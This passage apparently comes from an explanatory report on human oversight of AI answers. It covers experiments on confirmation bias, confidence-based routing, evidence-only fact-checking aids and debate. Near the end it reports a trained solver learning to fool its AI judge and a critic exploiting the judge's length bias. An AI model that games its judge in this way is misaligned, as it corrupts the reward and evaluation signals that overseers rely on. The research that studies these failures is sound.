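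Help made people more permissive when they had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Unaided, they let through 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% with suggested answers and 15.1% with the split task. With help, they also approved more of the safe plans, so their overall accuracy changed little. Whether fewer needless refusals justify letting more unsafe plans through depends on what the robot might do.

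### Choosing between the person and the model

A developer could have people answer without AI help and use their answer only where it is likely to be better than the model's. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and an unaided group's would give the right answer on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain with rules based on confidence. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked whichever rule did best on the test questions, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources. Rules based on the content of the question gained almost nothing.

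Confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three people. The models also repeated the same wrong answer in some of the cases that mattered most. On unsafe household tasks, one rule kept Sonnet's wrong answer in 39 cases where people were right, because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times it was asked.

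The 78.0% is also too high a target. If two people each flip a coin to answer a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but nobody can know in advance which one. Some of the people's right answers were surely lucky guesses too.

Still, on seven of the eight datasets, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A developer who replaced people with another model because it scored higher could lose many of those corrections.

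### Research that supports a wrong answer

People might catch more errors if they had time to investigate. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right 75% of the time.

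Half of the participants also got six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with these questions were 73% accurate and those without them were 74% accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone who accepted every AI answer without research would have been 75% accurate.

When the AI was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and still more confident after their research. Their confidence rose less than when the AI was right, so the research helped somewhat. But many said they had trusted the answer because they found nothing that contradicted it.

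Finding no error is weak evidence that an answer is right unless the search would probably have exposed a wrong one, just as a user's silence means little if she could not have seen the error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer one time in five. Someone who researches the answer and finds no contradiction should become about 79% confident in it. Among people given a wrong answer, a fifth would find the contradiction and drop to zero confidence, so the group's average confidence should fall to about 63%.

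In the experiment it rose, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The sources people found may also have been misleading on the 12 questions the AI got wrong, or too hard for non-specialists to interpret. The AI's guidance did not help much with that. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

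### Evidence instead of verdicts

People have less to agree with when an assistant shows them sources but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with an AI that fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. For each sentence, the AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work, and concentrated on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

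When the AI was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time and unaided people 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

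Choosing between the person and the model also worked here. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but only 60.5% of those it was least confident about, and people did better on those. Using the majority answer from unaided people for the least certain sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence was lower when it was likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found no such reliable signal in their more varied tasks.

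The benefit of evidence did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether help still works as people improve and, presumably, as the model changes.

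Shi and colleagues suggest another design, in which people record their own judgement before seeing any advice. This would at least preserve what they thought independently. It may not be enough by itself, because the teaching experts in the EduPanel experiment scored every video first and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

### Newer results for debate and critics

Debate has done better in recent experiments with people who hold strong or mistaken beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser.

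The adviser argued for a wrong answer half the time. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it. Debate especially helped people with mainstream views, who gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of conversations with the adviser.

Carro and colleagues got a similar result in October 2026 with scientific and technological subjects most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. They chose judges so that about half started with a false general belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after the debates, judges chose the wrong one of two possible answers on more than four in ten questions.

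Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

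Both experiments compared debate with an adviser who had been told what to argue, which is an easy baseline to beat. A real assistant gives the answer it considers best and is usually right, so accepting its answer often works well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had done better than simply accepting a leading model's answers. The two debate experiments don't provide such a test, but they show that hearing both sides protects people from a misleading adviser, which matters most if a developer suspects that the model is trying to mislead.

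The strongest recent result for critics comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a critic during training. They trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. The same model also learned to act as the critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so one's reward could rise only if the other's fell.

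Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the correct answers. The gain is small, but the solver also kept most of its accuracy as training continued, which matters more when a developer has no answer key and cannot tell when to stop training.

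In early runs, the critic also exploited the judge's bias towards length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way. The experiment used no human judges, and its mathematical problems had definite right answers, which most ethical questions lack.

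More capable models may also weaken these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research that compared four kinds of oversight, including debate. Debate succeeded most often when the methods were compared at the same gap in ability between overseer and model, but every method did worse as the model grew stronger.

None of these debate experiments involved private quarrels. In the email case, neither debater would know about the manager's request. But a debater assigned to defend the colleague would have to offer an innocent explanation, and the woman would read it before deciding whom to believe.
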